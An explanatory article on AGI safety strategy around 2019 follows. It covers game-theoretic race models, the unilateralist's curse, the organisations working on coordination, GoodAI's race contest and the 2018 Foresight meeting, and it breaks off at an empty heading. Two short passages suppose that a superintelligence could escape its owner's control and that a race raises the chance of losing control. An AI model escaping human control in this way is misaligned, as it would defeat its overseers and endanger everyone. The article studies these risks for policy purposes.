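# Coordination among AI developers and great powers in AGI safety strategy, around 2019

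## What coordination meant and who was working on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do most intellectual work at or above the human level. Between about 2017 and 2020, a small set of research institutes, charities and companies, all worried that AGI might end in catastrophe, worked on a problem that more computer science would not solve. Even if somebody works out how to build a safe AGI, companies and governments that want to be first have a reason to skip the safe method if it is slower. These organisations used "coordination" to mean getting developers and governments to hold back together, or at least to stop pushing one another to rush. They sought it between AI companies and between the great powers, which in practice meant the United States and China.

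People did not agree on the term AGI. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) defines it as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, and adds that a system could be general and still fairly crude. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Oxford, mostly avoided the term. In *AI Governance* (2018), he preferred "transformative AI", meaning advanced AI that could bring radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. The choice of term matters because a narrow system that is very good at breaking into computers could upset the balance between two states, and a policy that took effect only once AGI existed would not cover it.

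### Coordination, cooperation and the curse

Actors coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another's to avoid an outcome they all consider bad, with or without a formal agreement. Cooperation is narrower, because it requires each actor to do its part in a joint course of action on the understanding that the others will do theirs. Writers of the period often used the terms interchangeably, but basic game theory shows why the difference matters.

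Jesse Clifton's subject was conflict between advanced AI systems and the people who run them, but the games he used are the standard ones. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, describes a social dilemma as a game in which everyone does better if everyone cooperates, yet individual reasoning may lead each player to defect. Call the payoff for mutual cooperation R, for mutual defection P, for defecting on a cooperator T, and for cooperating with a defector S. Clifton requires that R exceed both P and S, and that 2R exceed T + S, so that cooperating beats taking turns at exploiting each other. He also requires a temptation, which can come from greed (T − R is positive) or from fear (P − S is positive). His examples give one player these payoffs:

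| Game | Both cooperate (R) | Only you cooperate (S) | Only you defect (T) | Both defect (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Chicken | 0 | −1 | 1 | −10 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, you do better by defecting whatever the other player does, so a friendly understanding is not enough without something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty. In the Stag Hunt, you want to cooperate if the other player will, and the only obstacle is doubt about whether they will, which talk and evidence can reduce. The way to get AI developers to cooperate therefore depended on which game they were playing. If two rivals who both neglect safety cause a disaster for everyone, then mutual defection is by far the worst result, and the situation starts to resemble Chicken, where each side hopes the other will give way.

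Race dynamics is the pressure on competitors to go faster, and to spend less on safety, because each expects the others to. Dafoe argued that when actors gain much more from being ahead of rivals than from doing well in absolute terms, they will trade away safety, transparency and accountability for a better chance of being ahead. Economists call part of this gain first-mover advantage, the additional benefit of developing or deploying a technology first. A formal model of race dynamics had already appeared in 2013.

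Unlike a race, which needs rivals, the unilateralist's curse can affect people who all want the same thing. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several actors who care only for the common good and can each take some step alone. If each acts whenever their own estimate of the step's value is positive, the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. In their plainest example, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 a grazier, Thomas Austin, judged that a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two from England. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

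If a step's true value is −1 and each actor's estimate has an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1, one actor alone will wrongly see a positive value about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N actors does so is 1 − (1 − 0.16)^N, or roughly 50% for four actors and about 97% for twenty. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that people in this position should be slower to act alone than their own judgment suggests, whether by talking first, discounting an estimate that nobody else shares, or deferring to the group. A later essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that the historical record does not support such a rule. The concession doesn't affect the formula, but it weakens the advice, since groups can also be wrong together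 and a lone dissenter is sometimes right.

### Three levels, and the people at each

The curse was mainly a worry about the safety organisations themselves and about researchers deciding what to publish. In 2018 the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, held a strategy meeting. The white paper on that meeting, *Artificial General Intelligence*, by lead author Allison Duettmann of the institute, Afanasjeva and colleagues, argued that regular meetings would build trust and common norms among safety groups and so help them avoid the curse. These groups wanted much the same outcome and mainly did not know one another's plans.

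AI developers are harder to bring together because they compete for money, staff and prestige, and each gains an advantage if it keeps going while a rival slows down. States compete too, but they also fear each other militarily, and there is no court above them. Problems at one level can also obstruct coordination at another. A company may sincerely offer to slow down, only to find that its own government sees this as losing to a foreign power.

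Most of the thinking about states came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a 2017 talk in Boston, Dafoe argued for urgent research on what he called AI grand strategy. A group soon formed around him at the FHI and became the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he said there were "almost a dozen of us". At the end of 2019 GovAI reported a core team of seven researchers and a network of 16 affiliates and collaborators. Anderljung's *Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) Annual Report* gave its purpose as studying the political challenges of transformative AI and advising decision makers. The researcher Jade Leung told the Future of Life Institute that one line of work compared China's AI capabilities with those of other countries.

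The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American charity, did more of the convening, funding and campaigning. Its *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records that 181 teams applied for AGI safety grants in 2018, requesting $47 million, and that FLI awarded $2 million. In the same year, FLI collected signatures from 244 organisations and 3,187 individuals for a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, and the California legislature endorsed the Asilomar Principles, a list of AI guidelines from an FLI conference. The weapons pledge tested a method that much of the later work relied on, a public promise by companies not to build something, although it was not about AGI as such.

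The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge worked on threats that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, including AI. It listed engagement with policymakers and industry as a regular part of its work, and it gave evidence to the British parliament's committee on AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley was mainly a technical organisation, working on the mathematics of making a powerful AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. It too responded to the White House's 2016 request for views on AI. The Foresight Institute, which also works on nanotechnology and cybersecurity, ran a yearly AGI strategy meeting. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, 2017), the first of its white papers, named cooperation in the run-up to AGI as one of three concerns, alongside cybersecurity and the nearer-term dangers of AI.

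Several of the largest technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 as a forum where they and civil society groups could discuss good practice. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, opened an Ethics & Society unit. Duettmann and colleagues listed governance, accountability and economic impact among its topics. OpenAI, then a non-profit in San Francisco, published a charter in 2018 and had policy staff who wrote about competition between laboratories. GoodAI, a Czech company trying to build AGI, offered prizes for ideas on how to defuse an AI race.

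The same people and organisations appear repeatedly in this work. Peter Eckersley attended the 2018 Foresight meeting for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and had moved to the Partnership on AI by the time the white paper came out. GovAI thanked FLI among its funders. In his agenda, Dafoe gave special thanks to Dario Amodei, among others. Amodei was then at OpenAI and later led its competitor Anthropic. The field was small enough to coordinate informally. These ties also mean that when five of the organisations declared coordination a priority, their judgments were far from independent.

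Oxford closed the FHI in 2024. GovAI had already left the university and has kept growing. In its report for 2025, it announced 11 new research scholars and work on how third parties could review developers' compliance. GovAI says former members have gone into government and to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How many projects would have to coordinate

Coordinating AGI developers requires knowing who they are. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, made the first attempt at a full list in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017). His sources were all public: 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists, web searches and what he already knew. He recorded each project's type of institution, country, size, stated goals, military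 connections, engagement with safety, and whether its code was open source.

Baum found 45 projects in 30 countries. Most were in companies or universities, and the three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, an academic effort in Lausanne. Almost all were in the United States or allied countries. The only projects wholly outside that group were in China or Russia, and all had strong academic or Western ties. The few with military connections were mostly American university groups with military research funding. Many projects shared staff, a parent organisation or joint work with another on the list. Most did no work on safety. Baum was still hopeful, because projects with so many links and such similar stated goals had a lot of room to cooperate on safety. Duettmann and colleagues took the survey as a sign of a "relatively cooperative" field.

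Three years later, Fitzgerald and colleagues updated the survey with a wider search and found 72 active projects in 37 countries, though the overall picture changed less than the count. They also corrected the 2017 figure from 45 to 70, so nearly all of the apparent growth came from better searching. Of those 70 projects, 57 were still active. Nine of the 72 had identifiable military connections, mostly through basic research, and the team saw no sign that any government was aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. Five projects were based in China, and six operated in both China and the United States. About half were now in private companies, and a few were openly dismissive of safety concerns.

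The surveys rest on published information, mainly in English, so they would tend to miss a secret military programme or a Chinese project that published little. A count of projects also gives a two-person start-up the same weight as DeepMind, although the largest projects in 2020 had more than 100 times the staff of the smallest. If only a handful of developers could plausibly build AGI, coordination would be easier because it would involve fewer than 72 parties. But the friendly ties among dozens of small academic groups would then be little evidence of whether that handful will cooperate. Baum noted that the six Chinese projects on his 2017 list were all small, but that some belonged to large organisations that could expand them quickly.

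### The case for starting with coordination

Duettmann made the argument for priority twice, first in the 2018 white paper and then with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, when they edited a special issue of the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*. In their call for papers, which closed in May 2019, they wrote that the AI safety community had recently begun to consider coordination as well as technical work. The issue later appeared as a book, *Artificial Superintelligence*, and in its preface Yampolskiy and Duettmann (2020) gave three reasons for the priority: multiplier effects, pragmatism and urgency.

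The claimed multiplier effects of coordination came from having more time. Nobody knew how long it would take to solve the technical, ethical and security problems of safe AI, and a race would shorten the time available. If developers could agree to slow down when necessary, every other kind of safety work would be more likely to be finished. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that developers would spend the extra months on safety and would keep the agreement even when they had most to gain from breaking it.

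The argument from pragmatism was that coordination is a familiar problem, unlike aligning a superhuman machine. Many of the relevant actors were already known, a research literature existed, and there were precedents for handling other high-stakes technologies. However, Duettmann and colleagues compared a possible AGI race with the nuclear and space races and thought it might well be harder to manage than either.

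Recent events made coordination seem urgent. Duettmann and colleagues pointed to the tariffs that Washington and Beijing were proposing against each other, signs of renewed nuclear proliferation and the beginnings of a military competition in AI. Dafoe, writing in the same year, described relations between China and the West as relatively cooperative. The two statements conflict less than they appear to, because Dafoe was comparing the relationship with other international arms races, and 2018 was mild by that standard, while Duettmann and colleagues were looking at which way things were moving.

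The special issue is modest evidence of a shift in the field. Judging by their titles, about half of its ten articles concern relations between several actors. One uses data from five schools to show how education officials could monitor tutoring software. The editors also used terms loosely. They described the unilateralist's curse as research efforts that duplicate or unknowingly counteract one another, which is a nuisance but a different problem from the rabbit one.

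### Dafoe's map of the subject

Dafoe gave a more careful statement in his Oxford agenda of August 2018. He separated AI safety, which concerns how to build AI, from AI governance, which concerns the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. He then divided governance into three clusters and compared them to parts of building a city. Research on the technical landscape, which covers what AI systems could do, when, and with what loss of safety, is like finding out the price and strength of steel. AI politics is like dealing with the developers, residents and businesses who want different things from the city and may harm one another in pursuing them. Ideal governance is like the master plan, the arrangement people would choose if they could cooperate well enough to choose one. Dafoe called ideal governance the least developed of the three.

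Coordination runs through the politics cluster, and there Dafoe offered six conjectures about when states are likely to cooperate on AI. It helps if they

1. see a strong common interest in an agreement;
2. trust each other in other matters;
3. agree on what compliance would consist of;
4. can check compliance easily, publicly and fast;
5. risk little if the other side cheats;
6. have little to gain from cheating themselves.

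He thought AI compared badly with other fields on the last four. It might do better on the first if governments came to see unrestricted racing as a threat to everyone's existence, and he thought the state of relations between China and the West helped on the second. Engineers could contribute through technical research, which might make it easier to check compliance and limit the damage from cheating.

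Dafoe also listed institutions that could take on the job, in rising order of power. A safety agency might only set standards. An inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would also verify compliance and authorise sanctions. A stronger body could enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would hold a monopoly on the dangerous technology, as American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946. Dafoe did not expect great powers to hand over such authority readily. But he raised the matter early because every party has some interest in rules for sharing the wealth and power that AI brings while nobody knows who will end up with them, and that interest fades once a likely winner emerges.

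### The view that it was too early

Many people thought this work was premature. According to a summary by Duettmann and colleagues, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, concluded in 2017 that it was too early to determine what government should do about AGI. In 2018 the White House, announcing a new committee on AI, said more bluntly that it was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts" and would not bind itself to international commitments based on fear of the worst case.

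Part of the objection is that AGI is far off. Dafoe answered with a survey of AI researchers, in which the median respondent gave about a 10% chance that AI would outdo humans at every task within a decade and about 25% within two. He warned that the respondents had no record of accurate forecasting and that nobody should rely on the numbers. He also recalled that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. People close to a technology can misjudge it badly in either direction, and AI researchers have also predicted breakthroughs that did not arrive.

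The complaint that AGI was too vague to plan for is harder to dismiss, because the people who favoured coordination partly agreed with it. Duettmann and colleagues worried that researchers used so many different terms that they could no longer tell real disagreements from verbal ones. Dafoe's third condition gives a concrete example of the same difficulty, since two governments cannot agree not to build something if they cannot say what would count as building it. Replacing "AGI" with "transformative AI" makes it easier to write a research agenda but does not help with drafting a treaty.

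The two camps differed most in how much warning they expected. Waiting is sensible if governments will see AGI coming and have years to respond. Dafoe instead asked readers to imagine that, one year from now, a leading laboratory realises that a big push could give it superhuman ability in fields such as cyber-operations or persuasion within 6 to 24 months. Even two years is very little time to negotiate an arms-control agreement from nothing, especially if the negotiators have never met.

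## The race model: why competition was expected to reduce safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, presented a mathematical model of how competition could lead AI developers to neglect safety. Each team in the model wants to avoid a disaster but also wants to finish first, and teams cut corners on safety even though they all understand the danger exactly.

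In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions don't affect this risk, because only the winner's AI is switched on.

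A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out higher values, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

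The maximum capability μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team gains exactly one point by dropping every precaution. If μ is 10, differences in skill usually outweigh that point. If μ is close to 0, recklessness almost entirely determines the winner, and the teams take no precautions at the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest picturing each team reducing its safety little by little as the others do the same.

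### Two teams that can see each other

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D and has safety level s. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the follower, because the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e. To overtake, the follower must make up the gap by lowering its own safety level to just below s − D, so overtaking is worth slightly less than s − D.

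Overtaking pays if s − D is greater than (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s > D/e. A leader who wants to stay in front therefore cannot go above D/e and has no reason to go below it. This is the result in the paper: the leader's safety level is D/e, or 1 if D is larger than e. The follower's options look like this when D = 0.2:

| Leader's safety level | Follower overtakes | Follower gives way, e = 1 | Follower gives way, e = 0.5 |
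|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | just under 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | just under 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |

With e = 1, giving way is worth nothing to the follower, so it will overtake if the leader's safety level is above 0.2. The leader therefore chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With e = 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4 without being overtaken, which lowers the chance of disaster to 60%. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower would overtake, because its payoff would be nearly 0.4, compared with 0.3 for giving way.

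The follower's choice limits how cautious the leader can be. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the follower's level in this case as (1 − e) × D/e, which is 0 when e = 1 and 0.2 when e = 0.5. At those levels the two scores are equal, so the leader would lose the race if it were any more cautious.

In the formula, halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety level, and so does doubling the lead. People who want great powers to cooperate tend to cite the effect of enmity, but the effect of the lead can support an argument for going faster.

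### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for any number of teams, n, under three conditions. The formulas below apply when μ is less than en in the top row, en − e + 1 in the middle row and e in the bottom row.

| Whose capability a team knows | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's, not even its own | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) |
| Only its own, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) |
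| Everybody's | D/e for the leader | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) |

The top row is the easiest to derive. All the teams are in the same position, so each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. It also adds ε to the chance of disaster if it wins, which is ε/n on average. The gain, εse/μ, equals the loss, ε/n, when s = μ/(en). Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption that teams don't know their own capability was close to the real position in 2013, when groups knew their own staff and budgets but not how hard AI was or which route would lead there.

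For higher μ, the chance of disaster is zero in the top row. In the middle row it is K^n/((n + 1)μ^n), where K stands for en − e + 1. In the bottom row one adds (μ − e)^(n + 1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n) to the expression in the table. Some values worked out from these formulas:

| Teams, enmity and μ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
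| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the model, lower enmity never increases the danger and usually reduces it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore proposed building trust between groups and nations, sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects ("Friendly teams make friendly AIs"). More teams usually increase the danger, which is another reason to encourage mergers. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks with safety, and with many entrants the winner is rarely weak. At enmity e = 0.5, five teams are safer than two once μ passes roughly 3.8. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, supports the general rule with a different model.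 It shows that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

Knowledge can increase the danger, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When every team's capability is public, the winner is reckless if the two leading teams are close, which is much more common if μ is high. The abstract's claim that danger rises the more teams know about one another is too broad, because in the last line of the table, publishing everyone's capability lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. Only the advantage of complete ignorance holds throughout, and no policy can produce that condition because laboratories already know their own capability.

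Even so, the finding was a problem for anyone who wanted developers to coordinate, because agreements need some openness. No developer will hold back because of a promise from a rival whose work it cannot observe. Armstrong and colleagues admitted in a footnote that secrecy could interfere with the trust they recommended.

### Luck, losers and the cost of safety

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck by giving a state a 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)) probability of winning, where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0 the result is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the model becomes the 2013 one. In the case they plotted, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. If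 small leads matter less than that, openness makes the race safer, because a state gains little by cutting corners.

The lesson about secrecy depends on how predictable research is. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and American, Soviet and German scientists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the Allied governments were confident that a bomb was within reach, and funding and secrecy followed. The example fits, but the world war that had started in the meantime would explain the secrecy just as well.

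The 2013 model underestimates the risk because it assumes a single winner, when losing teams also run tests that can go wrong. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as well, both sides took less care, since each bore the full burden of its own caution but shared the benefit. In their version without information about capabilities, with e = 1 and both sides' precautions counting equally, each side's safety level falls by half.

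It's less clear that safety always slows development. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that developers need at least some kinds of safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. This is surely right for ordinary reliability, and companies also risk losing customers and reputation, incentives that OpenAI researchers examined in 2019. But the objection doesn't apply to the precautions that matter most in the model. Those guard against an AI that performs well until it causes a disaster, so a developer that skips them loses nothing before then.

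Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that better safety techniques can also fail to reduce risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that choose between deploying a technology now and waiting until they know how to make it safe. When competitors are holding back from the riskiest versions, making those versions safer tempts them to deploy, which can cancel the safety gain or even raise the overall risk. The paper also qualifies the idea that close races are the most dangerous. If the rivals are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard will deploy the risky technology to try to get ahead, and the shared risk falls once it has caught up. If the enmity is only moderate, or the laggard is weak, it doesn't deploy that technology until it has caught up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links falling behind to greater risk-taking.

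In all of these models, the teams agree on how dangerous a given shortcut is. Real developers disagree enormously about this. The team that most underestimates the danger would give up the most safety, as in the unilateralist's curse, and would also gain a lead in the race.

### Races that go on for longer

The AI industry releases a new system every few months, so a model with a single choice and a single finish describes it poorly. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) has simulated teams compete over many rounds. Each round earns a small payoff, and the first team to complete them all wins a much larger prize. Careless teams work faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their winnings, or get caught and lose a round's payoff. A team may always be careful, never be careful, or start out careful and then copy its opponent's previous move. Teams copy whichever strategy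 is earning more.

When the prize is near, the result depends on the chance of disaster, p, and the speed advantage of carelessness, k. If everyone is careless, the prize arrives k times sooner but survives with probability 1 − p, so the competitors are better off all being careful if p > 1 − 1/k. The risk must be higher before individual developers choose care, because a careless team takes the whole prize from a careful one and half of it from another careless one. Care therefore spreads only if p > 1 − 1/(3k). With k = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

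When the risk of disaster is below 0.33, the whole group benefits from carelessness, and Han and colleagues call this range the innovation zone. Above 0.78, developers take care unprompted. Regulation has a dilemma to solve only between the two figures, and Han and colleagues warned that rules imposed without regard to the timescale could backfire. If the prize is very far off, each round's income matters more than winning, and careful strategies mostly do well even without a regulator.

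Han and colleagues made an important point about timing, but "innovation zone" is a misleading name when the danger is a catastrophe. They measured welfare by what the competitors earn. The thresholds stay the same when a disaster hits all the competitors, but neither version of the model includes payoffs for people outside the race. A 30% risk of disaster may be worth taking only for the competitors.

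By 2026 economists had models in which firms can stop and start again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose their speed at every moment, from zero to the maximum. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the current level of safety knowledge and then waits. If both firms are exactly at that level, they advance at the same rate as safety knowledge.

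The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and two self-interested firms will pace without a government telling them to. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Suppose that joint racing would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, and that safety advances half as fast as development at full speed. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the firms then do better pacing than racing once racing carries a risk of disaster above about 10% a year. That threshold is frighteningly high for everyone else because it counts only the firms' own losses.

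Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain in this model, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Armstrong and colleagues found almost the reverse in 2013, but their model gave each team only one decision, so a team could use information only to judge when a gamble was worthwhile. When firms interact repeatedly, they can also use information to respond to each other's cheating, which makes cheating less attractive. AI development looks much more like the repeated case, so the older warning about openness is a weak reason for keeping capabilities secret.

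### The argument over whether to race

Some people accept that races are dangerous but still think the United States should take part in this one. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) associates this view with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and with 2024 essays by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Its advocates believe that superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that China may be able to build it. They argue that if the democracies held back, an authoritarian state would gain that advantage, and that an unenforceable pact would restrain only the side that kept it. In November 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Writing the next month, Katzke and Futerman thought the idea had not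 yet had much effect on American military or industrial policy.

The 2013 model gives this position more support than its critics usually admit. If a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster, e is close to 1 and there is little to gain from letting the rival win. Since the leader's safety level is D/e, a country with a long lead can be careful at the end. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Amodei called for slowing development so that safety research could catch up. That is consistent with his earlier essay if the plan is to build a lead and then use it to slow down.

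The plan fails if the other side speeds up too. In the model, capability is fixed before anyone chooses, so D cannot respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes opponents more likely to race, in which case both go faster and the gap stays the same. They present the case for racing as a Prisoner's Dilemma but reject that description. They think the benefits of winning are smaller than advocates suppose and the risks added by racing are larger.

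Katzke and Futerman use the advocates' own assumptions to argue against a race. If superintelligence would cancel out a nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would have reason to attack the data centres before the system was finished. A machine able to defeat a superpower would also be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control. Even under control, it would give whoever ran it more power than a democracy could check. A state that recognised these dangers would prefer mutual restraint to winning, and would race only if it expected others to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the Stag Hunt and can be remedied by inspection.

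This is a good answer to people who believe in the decisive advantage, but it isn't meant for those who want American AI to lead for commercial reasons. It also depends on governments agreeing about the danger and on inspectors being able to find a secret project. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but Duettmann and colleagues thought in 2018 that dangerous and civilian uses of AGI would be hard to tell apart.

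Shared danger may not be enough to stop a race. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice between moving now and waiting, because it falls on both competitors whoever causes it, so only the fear of coming second matters. Fudenberg and Koh get the opposite result when the risk is high, because a leader in their model can lower the danger by pausing. The key difference is whether one developer's restraint makes disaster less likely or only changes who causes it. Restraint by one developer helps a good deal if it is one of two far ahead of the rest, but very little if it is one of ten close together.

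Concern about the political effects of a race continues in later work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would cut the time for safety research, make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it, and encourage secrecy that stifles public debate. Officials who feared falling behind might come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control.

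### Whether talk of a race creates one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, raised a different kind of objection, to the word "race" itself. If politicians and researchers keep saying that a race is under way, others will believe it and start racing. On this view, even a paper warning against racing can do harm.

Talk changes nothing in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a Stag Hunt a false rumour can start a race that neither side wanted. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a similar case. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than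 a thousand.

Duettmann and colleagues agreed that describing AI as a joint effort could help, and mentioned the physics laboratory CERN as the kind of project to imitate, but replied that changing the language might not be enough to overcome the strong incentives to compete. This seems right, because the prize in the 2013 model exists whatever the contest is called, and people can hardly negotiate over a pressure they have agreed not to mention. The objection works better as advice against announcing that a rival is racing without good evidence.

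### GoodAI asks the public

Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped to draw public attention to the problem. In May 2017 he joined a workshop at GoodAI's office in Prague, which the participants wrote up in *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017). They started from the danger described in the 2013 model and looked for incentives strong enough to influence even unknown developers. One suggestion was an anonymous "AI safety helpline", where a team could get advice without revealing what it was building. They also announced a public competition on the subject, with a launch planned for late 2017.

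GoodAI ran its *Solving the AI Race* competition from 18 January to 18 May 2018. It sought ways to deal with the risk that developers might skimp on safety or break agreements to deploy sooner, and the risk that a small group might keep the benefits. Entries could be policies, analyses or frameworks for thinking about the question. The organisers received 194 registrations from 41 countries, and 59 entries. Judges gave each shortlisted entry up to three points for impact, feasibility, ethics, novelty and the likelihood that the relevant actors would accept it.

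Marek Rosa, the founder of GoodAI, sat on the panel and announced the results in July. Six entries shared $15,000 (Rosa 2018, *Solving the AI Race finalists*). Three received $3,000 each: Kesavan Athimoolam's proposals for mitigating the race, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger's classification of global solutions to AI safety, and Ehrik Aldana's *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), which grew out of a seminar taught by Allan Dafoe. The runners-up received $2,000 each. David Klimek offered a framework for managing risk, and Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho proposed a guild of AI engineers. Gordon Worley's *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation* proposed that the industry set up a body to regulate itself, which Worley hoped would shift developers' incentives towards safety.

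The judges concluded that no entry was a complete solution, and Rosa said the next round would probably test proposals for robustness. The contest was a reasonable way to collect ideas for $15,000, but judges scoring feasibility could not establish that a rival company would join a guild.

In September GoodAI published its own roadmap, *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018), which follows an imaginary firm called C1 through three futures. In one, AI improves gradually and institutions have time to adapt. In another, developers take safety seriously, and the outcome depends on whether they work together or in secret. In the worst, C1 has built AGI while others are still racing, grows anxious and deploys it before the safety work is done. GoodAI recommended a consortium of developers that would begin with narrow AI or low-stakes safety questions and build trust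 from there. It said one of the biggest remaining challenges was finding the right incentives to cooperate at each stage.

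## The 2018 Foresight Institute meeting on coordination and great powers

On 7 June 2018, the Foresight Institute held a one-day meeting in San Francisco on how the organisations and countries that might build AGI could coordinate. The date comes from GCRI's *Artificial Intelligence*, a news page from Seth Baum's think tank. Two GoodAI staff took part, just after GoodAI's contest had closed. Foresight Institute's *June update* places the meeting next to Effective Altruism Global, a conference for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. The white paper that Allison Duettmann and nine co-authors wrote afterwards is a good record of what this circle believed about coordination, including several beliefs that events have since tested.

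### How the subject was chosen

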